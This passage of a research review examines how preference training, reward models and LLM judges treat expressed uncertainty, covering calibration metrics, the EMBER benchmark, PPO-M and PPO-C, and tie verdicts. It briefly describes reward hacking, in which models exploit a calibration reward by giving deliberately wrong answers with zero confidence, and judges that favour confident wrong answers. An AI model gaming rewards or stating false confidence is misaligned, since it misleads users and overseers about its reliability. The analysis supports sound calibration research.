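Strengtheners and weakeners are both slightly more common in rejected answers, so the data show no preference for strengtheners over plain text. In pairwise comparisons, annotators chose plain text 9% more often than text with strengtheners. They chose text with weakeners 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with strengtheners. These figures do not fit a single scale of preference, because two styles that lose to plain text by the same margin should then be about equally popular. The comparisons probably involve different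 kinds of answers. One of the four datasets also appears from its name to be synthetic, so some of these choices may not come from people.

The correlation between weakeners and rejection may have little to do with how annotators feel about doubt. Writers tend to hedge when they know less, so an annotator who rejects wrong answers will also tend to reject weakeners. Among the chat models' own answers, for example, those with weakeners were correct much less often. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers would have to show annotators the same answer with and without a weakener.

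Even a small difference in the labels could matter after training. If no pair has a weakener in both answers, an answer with a weakener loses 52.9% of the time, which corresponds to a reward penalty of log(5.02 / 4.47), or about 0.12. Under the formula for the optimal policy, with β = 0.2, this penalty would reduce the share of answers with weakeners from 10% to 6%. But the OpenAssistant model's penalty for a weakener, compared with a plain statement, is about 50 times as large. Either the unfinished responses inflated the measured penalty, or the reward model learned more from the labels than these frequencies show.

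### A number attached to the answer

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models preferred the high-confidence or the low-confidence copy of an identical answer. They took pairs from RewardBench, added an instruction that explained a confidence scale from 0 to 10, and attached a random score to each answer, between 7 and 10 for high confidence and between 0 and 3 for low confidence.

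The reward models consistently preferred an answer with a high score to the same answer with a low score, whether it was the better or the worse answer in the original pair. When the worse answer had the high score and the better answer had the low one, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without scores. The bias also appeared in a DPO-trained chat model, whose probabilities define a reward, so it is not limited to separate reward models.

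Only the score differed between the copies, so this is better causal evidence than a count of weakeners. Preferring high confidence is reasonable when the answer is good, so the bias shows in the results for worse answers. The models may simply favor larger numbers, since their training data rarely contain confidence scores. Replacing "Confidence" with an irrelevant label would test this.

The researchers also asked chat models to rate their own confidence on common-sense multiple-choice questions. Two models with only supervised fine-tuning used a fairly wide range of scores, while versions with preference training mostly chose scores near the top. One of these versions was trained with DPO and the other with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF.

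Whether such scores are too high depends on how often the answers are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 60 answers, of which 45 are correct, and 60% confidence in 40 answers, of which 24 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

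Confidence scores can have a low ECE without being useful. The same model would have an ECE of zero if it stated 69% every time, because 69 of its 100 answers are correct, but a reader could no longer tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the scores carry no information about which answers are right.

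### Two ways to change the reward

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each labelled pair yields four texts, because both the better and the worse answer appear once with a high score and once with a low one. The loss for each pair is:

−log sigmoid(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − log sigmoid(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high))

Minimising it trains the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence in the better answer and low confidence in the worse one. The method needs no new human labels.

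The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence score from an answer, obtains the reward r̂ for the remaining text and compares this with a running average r̄ of recent rewards. The policy then receives:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, an answer with a reward of 2 earns 2.8 when the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 when it states 10%. For an answer with a reward of 0, the totals are −0.8 and 0.8. Stating zero confidence always earns exactly the average, however bad the answer is.

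PPO-C gives the model no reason to state moderate confidence. Because the reward is linear in the stated confidence s, a model that expects its answer to be even slightly better than average does best to state 100%. An above-average reward also doesn't mean the answer is correct.

The next table shows results for Llama 3 8B answering without reasoning first. The control run used the original reward model but, like PPO-M, included requests for a confidence score in some of the training prompts. SciQ is a set of science exam questions.

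| Training | CommonsenseQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SciQ accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 | 87.3% | 0.093 | 0.607 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 | 91.1% | 0.068 | 0.651 |
| Control | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 | 90.4% | 0.096 | 0.505 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 | 89.8% | 0.027 | 0.612 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 | 90.6% | 0.032 | 0.589 |

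Both remedies reduce ECE with little loss of accuracy. MT-Bench scores also hardly change, at 8.05 for PPO-M and 7.87 for PPO-C, against 8.00 for ordinary PPO. On these two datasets, however, AUROC stays about the same or falls compared with ordinary PPO. The models learned to state lower confidence, but their confidence scores separate correct answers from wrong ones no better than those of ordinary PPO.

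The control run is the clearest evidence that a biased reward model can teach overconfidence. Its AUROC is close to 0.5, and its accuracy and ECE add up to almost exactly 1 on both datasets, as would happen if the model gave a confidence of 10 out of 10 for nearly every answer. Ordinary PPO used the same reward model, but its prompts did not ask for confidence scores, so the reward model could rarely reward high ones.

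Ordinary PPO harmed calibration less than Leng and colleagues suggest. They write that it worsens calibration, but ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons between the fine-tuned Llama model and its PPO version. For the other model, Mistral 7B, the changes were mostly small and went in both directions. Confidence can still rise when ECE falls. On school maths problems, with step-by-step reasoning, Llama's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was the sum of its accuracy and ECE, which rose from 98.5% to 99.6%.

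### Probabilities before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the best-known comparison of output probabilities before and after reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions, it treats the probability of each letter from A to D as the model's confidence in that option. These probabilities closely matched the share of correct answers before reinforcement learning, and less closely afterwards.

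*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) explains why pretraining should produce calibrated probabilities. If a model would predict better with its probabilities for some group of texts multiplied by a constant, ordinary training will make that change. Suppose that answer A is right in 70% of cases that look the same to the model, and B is right in the rest. If q is the probability the model gives to A, pretraining minimises −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. Reinforcement learning with one point per correct answer maximises 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which keeps rising until q = 1. The reward-maximising model always answers A, and its probabilities no longer show that it will be wrong 30% of the time. A penalty for drifting from the starting model reduces this effect but doesn't remove it; with a penalty weight of β = 0.2, the optimal q is about 0.95.

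The more recent *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of preference training by comparing the base version of Mistral 7B with a supervised fine-tuned version and a version further trained with DPO. It measures calibration over the meanings of answers instead of their exact wording. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This supports the view that preference training damages calibration more than supervised fine-tuning does, though only for one small model family.

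Calibrated probabilities are not always desirable. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model with calibrated probabilities must produce some falsehoods, for example about birthdays that appear only once in its training data. A model that said "I don't know" whenever it could not answer would make no such errors, but it would be uncalibrated in this sense. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already described post-training as a way to reduce false statements that also makes the model less calibrated. Users who see only the text cannot see the model's probabilities, so it matters more to them whether the model admits that it doesn't know.

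It is hard to tell how far these findings apply to current commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the developers' reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they describe their review as an illustration and not a full survey. They also attribute part of the problem to the chat format, citing *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), which found that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

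Sahoo (2026) tried to damage Qwen3-8B's calibration by using reinforcement learning to reward it for agreeing with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for confident language. Despite the paper's title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo found no significant effect. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38). The training was short, and the model often did not adopt the planted answers. Sahoo measured probabilities over answer letters, so the model's wording may have changed more than its ECE.

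### Rewards for correct answers

Many recent models are also trained with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. This training uses no human preferences, but it can also raise confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a reward for correct final answers. On problems from a 2024 maths competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Overconfidence, measured as ECE over only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper uses this measure because ordinary ECE can fall just from a model getting more answers right.

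The example with answers A and B also explains the effect on probabilities. It doesn't explain stated confidence scores, because a reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on them. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) places this reward at the overconfident end of a spectrum because it is the limit of rewards that penalise overconfidence less and less. By the paper's own definition, though, the reward favours neither overconfidence nor underconfidence, so it doesn't correct a model that starts out overconfident.

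*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports such a starting point in three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. On maths problems, the models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and they also gave high scores to wrong answers. All three had gone through several kinds of training, so the result does not show which kind was responsible.

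Adding a reward for calibration helped only partly. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. ECE fell, but AUROC did not improve. When the trained model moved from an easier set of problems to a harder one, its success rate dropped by 39.1%, but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety in the model's confidence values during training. The learning signal for a confidence value is proportional to how often the model outputs it, so a model that almost never outputs "30%" learns little about when it should. To fix this, they first fine-tune the model on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale.

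The extra point for a correct answer in that reward removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. With the penalty −(c − z)² alone, a model that is 50% sure earns −0.25 on average if it answers honestly, but it can earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. With the extra point, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0. Tan and colleagues found that models learn to exploit badly designed rewards of this kind on practical datasets.

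### The incentive to guess

Benchmarks create a similar incentive even if developers never train on them directly. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model that is 20% sure gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, which uses a language model as the grader, gives partial credit at most.

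They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to subtract t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and a guess with a 20% chance of success loses 2.2 points on average. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, which would correspond to a threshold of two thirds.)

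The arithmetic shows that guessing improves a benchmark score, but not how much of today's overconfidence this incentive causes. A benchmark affects a model only through what developers do with the results, such as releasing the most accurate version or training on similar tasks. Kalai and colleagues did not test whether a different scoring rule leads to more cautious models. They also point out that RLHF reduces some false statements, such as common misconceptions, so it can make a model more truthful while making it less willing to express doubt.

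### Do chat models hedge too much?

Users also make the opposite complaint, that chatbots hedge everything. Both complaints can be true of the same answer. For example, the answer "Water boils at 85 °C on the summit of Mount Everest. Boiling water can cause serious burns, so please consult an experienced guide" contains a needless caveat but expresses no doubt about a wrong temperature. Refusing to answer is also different from expressing uncertainty, and so is giving a balanced reply to a question such as whether eating meat is wrong. A model may present several views on that question because people disagree about values, even if it lacks no relevant facts.

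Training can make some kinds of cautious language more common and others less common. Annotators might penalise "I'm not sure" in an answer about a capital city and reward a warning in an answer about medicine. A model can also avoid commitment by being vague, without hedging words such as "perhaps", and reward models tend to give vague answers higher scores. Counting everything that sounds cautious would therefore be a poor measure of whether a model admits factual uncertainty.

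ECE does not apply to most of these cases, because a safety warning or a balanced reply has neither a confidence score nor a correct answer to compare it with. For refusals, researchers can measure how often a model declines a question that it had enough information to answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) measured this on a 50-item test. When instructed to abstain if evidence was lacking, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined 10% of the answerable items. This shows that asking for more abstention can make models decline questions they could answer. It does not show that chat models refuse too often by default, because the instruction encouraged caution, the 10% represents at most five items, and the models are no longer current.

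On factual questions, the small open models of 2026 rarely state a confidence below 0.5, even when they are wrong, so their numbers show little sign of excessive doubt. Their wording could still be more cautious than their numbers. But frequent weakeners would not prove that a model is well calibrated because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, a model that hedges every response gives the reader no useful signal.

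Too much hedging hurts users, but they may recover from it more easily than from overconfidence. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues also ran interactive versions of their trivia game, with 50 questions and feedback after each one. In one version, five correct answers among the first 20 questions came with weakeners. Participants made the right decision 66% of the time in those early rounds and 98% once the markers were reliable. In another version, five wrong answers among the first 20 came with strengtheners. Participants started higher, at 76%, but reached only 86% in the later rounds. They had also begun to rely more often on answers with weakeners, although all of those answers were wrong.

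## Do LLM judges mark down answers that admit uncertainty?

Chat models express too little doubt in their own answers, but this doesn't show how they treat doubt in the answers they judge. A judge could ignore a phrase such as "I'm not sure" and check only whether the claim is right. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests whether judges do this with EMBER, a benchmark that adds phrases expressing doubt (weakeners) or certainty (strengtheners) to answers without changing whether they are correct.

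### How EMBER works

The first part of EMBER contains 2,000 answers to factual questions, half from GPT-4 and half from Newbing, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The judge sees the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and must say "Yes" or "No" to whether the model's answer is correct. People had already labelled every answer. The second part contains 823 instructions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. The judge must pick the correct one and can't declare a tie. The researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

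The markers were sampled, in proportion to their frequency, from the 20 weakeners and 20 strengtheners that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had found most often in model output. GPT-4o worked them into the answers. The researchers then checked the results and edited about 2% of the single answers and 4% of the paired answers.

One instruction asks for the first prime number above 50. The correct answer without a marker is "The first prime number that comes after 50 is 53." The version with a weakener adds "I'm not sure, but" to the start of that sentence. The incorrect answer is 51, which is 3 × 17. A judge that considers only correctness should choose 53 in both versions.

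### Single answers

The table shows how often five judges agreed with the human label on GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were correct and 156 incorrect.

| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, with weakener | Incorrect, plain | Incorrect, with weakener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
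| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 88.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

The figures for GPT-4-turbo differ from the paper's main results because the main table swapped this judge's values for correct and incorrect answers. Averaging the appendix's separate results for the two question collections reveals the swap. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on correct answers fell by 3.2 points, but the main table shows it rising from 86.5% to 88.5%, so the paper describes this judge as an exception that favors epistemic markers.

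All five judges rejected more answers when a weakener was present, whether the answers were right or wrong. This makes them look better at spotting errors, but correct answers far outnumber wrong ones. GPT-4o would mark 81% of GPT-4's answers correct in the plain version and 64% in the hedged one, although the content is the same and 84% are actually correct. Strengtheners also lowered acceptance of correct answers, but only by 1.5 points for GPT-4o and 4.9 for Llama-3-8B.

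The paper concludes that more capable judges are less sensitive to markers. This is true within the Llama family, but GPT-4o lost 19.0 points on GPT-4's correct answers, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo lost only 5.2. The loss also depends on which model wrote the answers. On Newbing's correct answers, GPT-4o lost 6.6 points and Llama-3-8B lost 25.8.

About a quarter of the sampling list consists of weakeners that do more than express doubt: "seems unlikely", "I don't know", "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and "not be entirely accurate". A judge that reads "it seems unlikely that" as a denial has understood it correctly. GPT-4o switched from accepting to rejecting 19.4% of the correct answers, so these four phrases could in principle account for all the switches. The paper doesn't report results for each phrase, which would show whether they do.

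### What the human comparison tested

Nine people judged 100 of the single-answer items. Three saw the plain versions, three the versions with strengtheners and three the versions with weakeners. Their accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% respectively. Each version received 300 judgments, so the 0.3-point difference is one judgment.

This is good evidence that people do not share GPT-4o's reaction. A weakener lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about ten points over all 2,000 answers, while chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points between two groups of 300 human judgments. But the comparison can't rule out a small effect. Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell by only about one point over the same 2,000 answers, and a human bias of that size would have gone unnoticed. Annotators also agreed less on answers with weakeners (a kappa of 0.68, against 0.79 for plain answers), though different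 people judged the two versions.

An accuracy of 87% is low for a task that is mostly matching an answer to a reference. Some of the labels may be wrong. One of the paper's examples is a question about the name of a character's boyfriend. The reference is "Rick" and the answer also names Rick, but it is labeled "incorrect".

The human test is compatible with the preference data in which annotators chose text with weakeners less often than plain text. Participants were instructed to decide whether the answer matched the reference, and someone can accept "I'm not sure, but it's 53" as correct and still prefer a plain "it's 53". The test did not ask participants to compare pairs, because the participants' own knowledge would have affected the result.

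### Pairs of answers

In the second part of EMBER, the effect of a weakener depends on which answer contains it:

| Judge | No markers | Weakener on correct answer | Weakener on incorrect answer | Weakener on both | Penalty (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% | 78.9% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% | 87.2% | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% | 81.0% | 1.0 |
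| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% | 91.4% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% | 93.1% | 0.6 |

When only the correct answer contained a weakener (a phrase expressing uncertainty), accuracy fell by 5.0 points for GPT-4o and 30.2 points for Llama-3-8B, which then chose the wrong answer more often than the right one. When both answers contained a weakener, accuracy stayed close to its original level or rose slightly, so difficulty evaluating hedged text does not by itself explain the drops.

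The last column estimates the penalty for hedging with the method used earlier for position bias, which takes half the difference between the log-odds of a correct verdict when the weakener is on the incorrect answer and when it is on the correct one. GPT-4o lost only 5.0 points because most of the pairs were easy for it. With a penalty of 0.6, a hedged answer would win only about 35% of the time against an equally good plain one. The true rate may be even lower, because averaging over easy and hard pairs tends to hide how much a weakener matters in close ones.

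In a further experiment with closer contests, Llama-3-70B compared answers from GPT-4o with answers from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Either answer, both or neither could be correct. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the time without markers, but only 22.8% after the researchers added weakeners to its answers. This shift of 1.6 in log-odds is larger than the same judge's 1.1 in the main test. Real models rarely hedge this much, though. If GPT-4o had hedged one answer in ten and its win rate had fallen proportionally, it would have won about 55% of the time.

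The researchers also tried two changes to Llama-3-70B's prompt: a warning that epistemic markers may be misleading, and a request to reason before answering. They report that both made the judge more robust. When the judge compared pairs of answers, reasoning cut the loss from a weakener on the correct answer from 16.5 to 7.7 points. But it also raised accuracy on unmarked pairs from 88.5% to 94.8%, and the penalty in log-odds fell only from 1.1 to 0.8, so the judge had mainly become better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. When it graded single answers, reasoning increased the loss on GPT-4's correct answers from 3.0 to 13.6 points. With the warning, that loss was 4.3 points.

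### Later tests

In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) repeated the experiment with milder hedges such as "I think" and "probably". They wrote assertive and hedged answers to 320 simple factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English). Their only judge was GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, which always saw a reference answer.

The judge did not penalize hedging when it graded single answers, accepting 99.92% of correct hedged answers and 99.84% of correct assertive ones. A pilot on 80 items had shown a large penalty, with acceptance of 60% for hedged answers and 95% for assertive ones, but some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous. The gap disappeared after the researchers rewrote those sentences and enlarged the test. This strengthens the suspicion that some of EMBER's single-answer effect comes from the wording of its weakeners,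 but does not prove it, because EMBER used a different judge and different questions.

In pairs, the preference was almost total:

| Pair | Assertive answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, assertive incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

GPT-4o-mini almost never chose a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one. But when both answers were correct, it chose the assertive one nearly every time, even though it could have declared a tie. Datta and Baitalik suggest that the short factual format favours answers that resemble the reference, and they do not claim that judges dislike hedging in general. Position and length also matter most when two answers are close in quality. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found a similar pattern in typed decision models, which return a probability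 for each verdict instead of text. Most irrelevant cues mainly changed verdicts that the model had been unsure of.

The closest evidence on judges from 2025 comes from a test of confident tone by Zhou, Huang and colleagues. They rewrote the better answer to be less assertive and the worse answer to be more assertive. This reversed 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, 10.3% of o4-mini's, 11.6% of DeepSeek-R1's and 17.7% of Qwen3-8B's. Four models fine-tuned for judging did worse, with rates from 26.3% to 68.4%. Because both answers were changed, the test doesn't isolate the effect of expressing uncertainty.

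EMBER has a comparable condition, with a weakener on the correct answer and a strengthener on the incorrect one. This reversed 3.9% of GPT-4o's correct verdicts and 20.7% of GPT-3.5-turbo's. Zhou, Huang and colleagues report a much higher rate for GPT-3.5-turbo, 35.3%, so the choice of answers and the style of rewriting matter a good deal. Differences between judges tested in separate studies, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are therefore hard to interpret.

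There is less evidence on the judges of 2026. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* covers nine biases, including reactions to emotional tone and fake citations, in models as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it doesn't test how they react to expressions of uncertainty.

All five judges in EMBER are chat or instruction-tuned models. The benchmark does not include their base versions or versions with only supervised fine-tuning, so its results show that such models penalise weakeners when they judge, but not that RLHF causes this.

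Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested three reward models that, judging by their names, derive from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, its instruction-tuned version and a version trained with reinforcement learning. The test of confident tone reversed 20.6%, 20.7% and 18.6% of their correct verdicts, respectively, differences well within sampling error. If all three were trained on the same preference data, the earlier training of the underlying model made little difference to this bias. It may have mattered more for specific-looking detail, where the rates were 38.2%, 18.9% and 14.8%. But reward models are themselves trained on preferences, so this comparison can't replace one between LLM judges.

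### When is a penalty legitimate?

Whether a judge should mark down an answer for containing a weakener depends on the judge's task and the information it has. In EMBER's single-answer test, the judge has the reference answer and must assess only correctness. A weakener that leaves the claim intact has no bearing on that assessment, so rejecting the answer because of it is a mistake.

When a judge has no reference answer, a hedge is evidence that an answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 64.0% of models' hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. If one model hedges and another doesn't, exactly one of them is right, and their errors are independent, then the unhedged answer is right about 73% of the time (log-odds of 1.0). By that standard, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o do not penalize hedging excessively in EMBER's pairs. Their penalties reduce accuracy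 because EMBER adds hedges to right and wrong answers alike, and the judge has no way to detect this.

This defence has limits. The percentages pool different questions, so if models hedge more on hard ones, a hedge is weaker evidence about which of two answers to the same question is right than the percentages imply. Hedging was also a poor guide to errors overall in the same study, where 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge and hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56.

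A judge of helpfulness also has to consider what the reader will do. Suppose the reader checks hedged answers and relies on plain ones, as most participants in the trivia game of Zhou, Hwang and colleagues did. If checking costs c and relying on a wrong answer costs L, a hedge is worthwhile when

P(answer is wrong) > c / L

When a mistake is five times as bad as having to check the answer, a hedge is worthwhile if the answer has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. A hedge is therefore useful on an answer with a 40% chance of being wrong, but on the boiling point of water at sea level it only wastes the reader's time.

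A judge that knows whether the answer is right should prefer the plain version of a right answer, which saves a needless check, and the hedged version of a wrong one, which may prompt a useful check. GPT-4o-mini's preference for assertive answers when both were correct is therefore defensible if the verdict is about usefulness. When both were incorrect, it usually declared a tie, but when it picked a winner, it chose the assertive answer almost four times as often as the hedged one, which usefulness can't justify. A general preference for confidence would produce this pattern, whereas a preference for useful information would favour the hedged answer. The reward models that favoured high confidence scores even on worse answers failed in the same way.

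In medical answers, the form of a hedge matters too. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives 2 points out of 5 for a generic hedge, such as advice to consult a doctor, and 3 for naming the source of the doubt, such as a missing chest X-ray. For full marks, an answer must separate established conclusions from probable, possible and unresolved ones and, where relevant, suggest a way to reduce the uncertainty. Most of EMBER's weakeners would score badly on this scale even when the claim is doubtful, because a phrase like "I'm not sure" doesn't explain the doubt.

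Criteria written for a particular question can reward hedging. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) trained a medical model against such criteria. In one example, a user asks for a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. The criteria deduct 10 points for claiming that the tea works as well as antidepressants and award 7 for discussing the trial evidence while preserving uncertainty about the effects. The original model made the overconfident claim, and the trained one did not. This is a single case chosen as an illustration, but it shows that a grader doesn't have to penalize all uncertainty.

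Experts may not always agree on such criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed doctors' verdicts on whether medical answers met given criteria. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a case involved uncertainty that more information could have reduced, while uncertainty that nobody could resolve made no difference. The effect accounted for only about 3% of the variation, but it suggests that missing information makes it harder to say what a good answer is.

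None of these studies varies whether a hedge is warranted and measures how an LLM judge responds. A test could use questions that a model answers correctly 95% of the time and questions that it answers correctly half the time, and show the judge each answer with and without a weakener. On average, a judge that values calibration should penalise weakeners in the first group and reward them in the second.

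### Why vagueness can escape the penalty

An LLM judge can penalise weakeners such as "I'm not sure" and still reward vague answers. GPT-4o penalises weakeners in EMBER, and it was one of the three LLM judges that chose vague answers more often than people did in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues. The two results are compatible because weakeners and vague statements reduce the risk of error in different ways.

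In the example of water boiling on Mount Everest, the hedged answer makes one claim, that the water boils at about 70 °C, and admits that it could be wrong. The vague answer makes several claims that are almost certainly true, and its wording signals no doubt. A judge that looks for false statements will find none in the vague answer, and a judge that rewards coverage will find more to credit there. The missing temperature is easy to overlook unless the judge checks whether the reply answers the question.

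This advantage should disappear when the judge has a reference answer of 70 °C, because the vague reply contains nothing that matches it. So the contrast is most likely in open-ended comparisons, where the judge has no list of points that a good answer must contain. This explanation is still a hypothesis, since EMBER varied only the markers and Bharadwaj and colleagues varied only the level of detail. A test would need four versions of each answer, specific and vague, each with and without a weakener. If judges respond to the open admission of doubt, they should rank the specific answer with a weakener below the vague answer without one, even where readers prefer the specific answer.

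## When do LLM judges avoid a clear verdict?

An LLM judge can hedge by declaring a tie, giving a middling score or abstaining. Current judges rarely hedge when they compare two answers under a plain instruction. They hedge more often when they score answers one at a time, or when the prompt pushes them towards a tie. Some hedges are correct, such as a tie between two equally good answers.

### Ties that the judge declares

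People tend to call ties when differences are small. In votes from Chatbot Arena, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models, but 21.1% when the models were closely matched. An LLM judge's ties are well founded if it calls them on the same pairs as people do.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) checked this in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* with questions that require combining several facts. They wrote 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion but one omitted or weakened a step in the evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. In another 100 pairs, one answer was only slightly more specific, and at least one annotator saw a tie in 96.

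When the prompt simply asked which answer was better, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer in nearly every pair of the first set. When the prompt told the judges to put correctness first, they called a tie on 96–100% of the second set, much as people did. But with this prompt, Claude also called a tie in 28.5% of its verdicts on the first set, and DeepSeek V4-Flash did so in 21.0%.

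These extra ties rarely matched people's. Claude tied on 42 of the 100 pairs, and people had seen a tie in only 5 of those, close to the 4 or so expected if Claude's ties were random. The percentages also imply that 27 of the 42 pairs tied in one order of the answers but not the other, which would be odd if Claude had really found them equal. But this hardly amounts to a habit of avoiding verdicts, because both answers were correct and a judge told to put correctness first had some reason to call them equal.

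Without such instructions, judges tend to declare too few ties. Mikhailov and colleagues' judges declared far fewer than people did, and GPT-5 seldom declared one in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026). When GPT-5 rated answers separately from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different numbers and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. The researchers then had it compare answers directly, with a tie allowed. On 3,662 pairs that had received equal scores but were not equal by the study's reference standard, it named a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. GPT-5 could therefore detect differences that its separate scores had not shown. The result does not show whether it would also name a winner when there was no difference.

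### Ties that researchers record

Many studies record a tie when a judge's verdict changes after the two answers swap positions. The researchers assign this tie, even though the judge may have picked a winner both times.

In *WARP*, Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) present a method for selecting reviews so that a summary reflects how common each opinion is. Five LLM judges compared the resulting summaries with those from a standard method, in both orders, and the researchers counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. For summaries based on five reviews, Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest tie rate, 46%, and Amazon Nova Pro the highest, 79%.

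Thakur and colleagues interpret higher tie rates as stronger position bias, but their prompt also allowed the judges to answer "tie". A tie rate of 46% could come from a judge that declares a tie in both orders on 40 of 100 pairs and changes its winner on 6 when the order is swapped, or from one that never declares a tie and changes its winner on 46. Claude Sonnet 4 was very consistent in Mikhailov and colleagues' swap test, so it may have declared many of these ties itself, although the tasks differ.

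Constructed ties can come almost entirely from position bias. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) combined four calls into one vote and examined the votes that split evenly between the two answers. At temperature 0, a Qwen judge produced 929 even splits, and in 905 of them it had picked the first-listed answer in all four calls. Almost all of a Gemma judge's even splits also came from position.

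A constructed tie can still be some evidence that two answers are close in quality, because order matters most when they are. How close they must be for order to change the verdict depends on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on news summaries depended so heavily on position that ties constructed from them would give little information about the summaries.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) separates indifference from verdicts that depend on the order of the responses. Its judges can declare "no preference", but if swapping the order changes the verdict, the method picks a winner at random. This adds some noise but avoids recording position bias as indifference.

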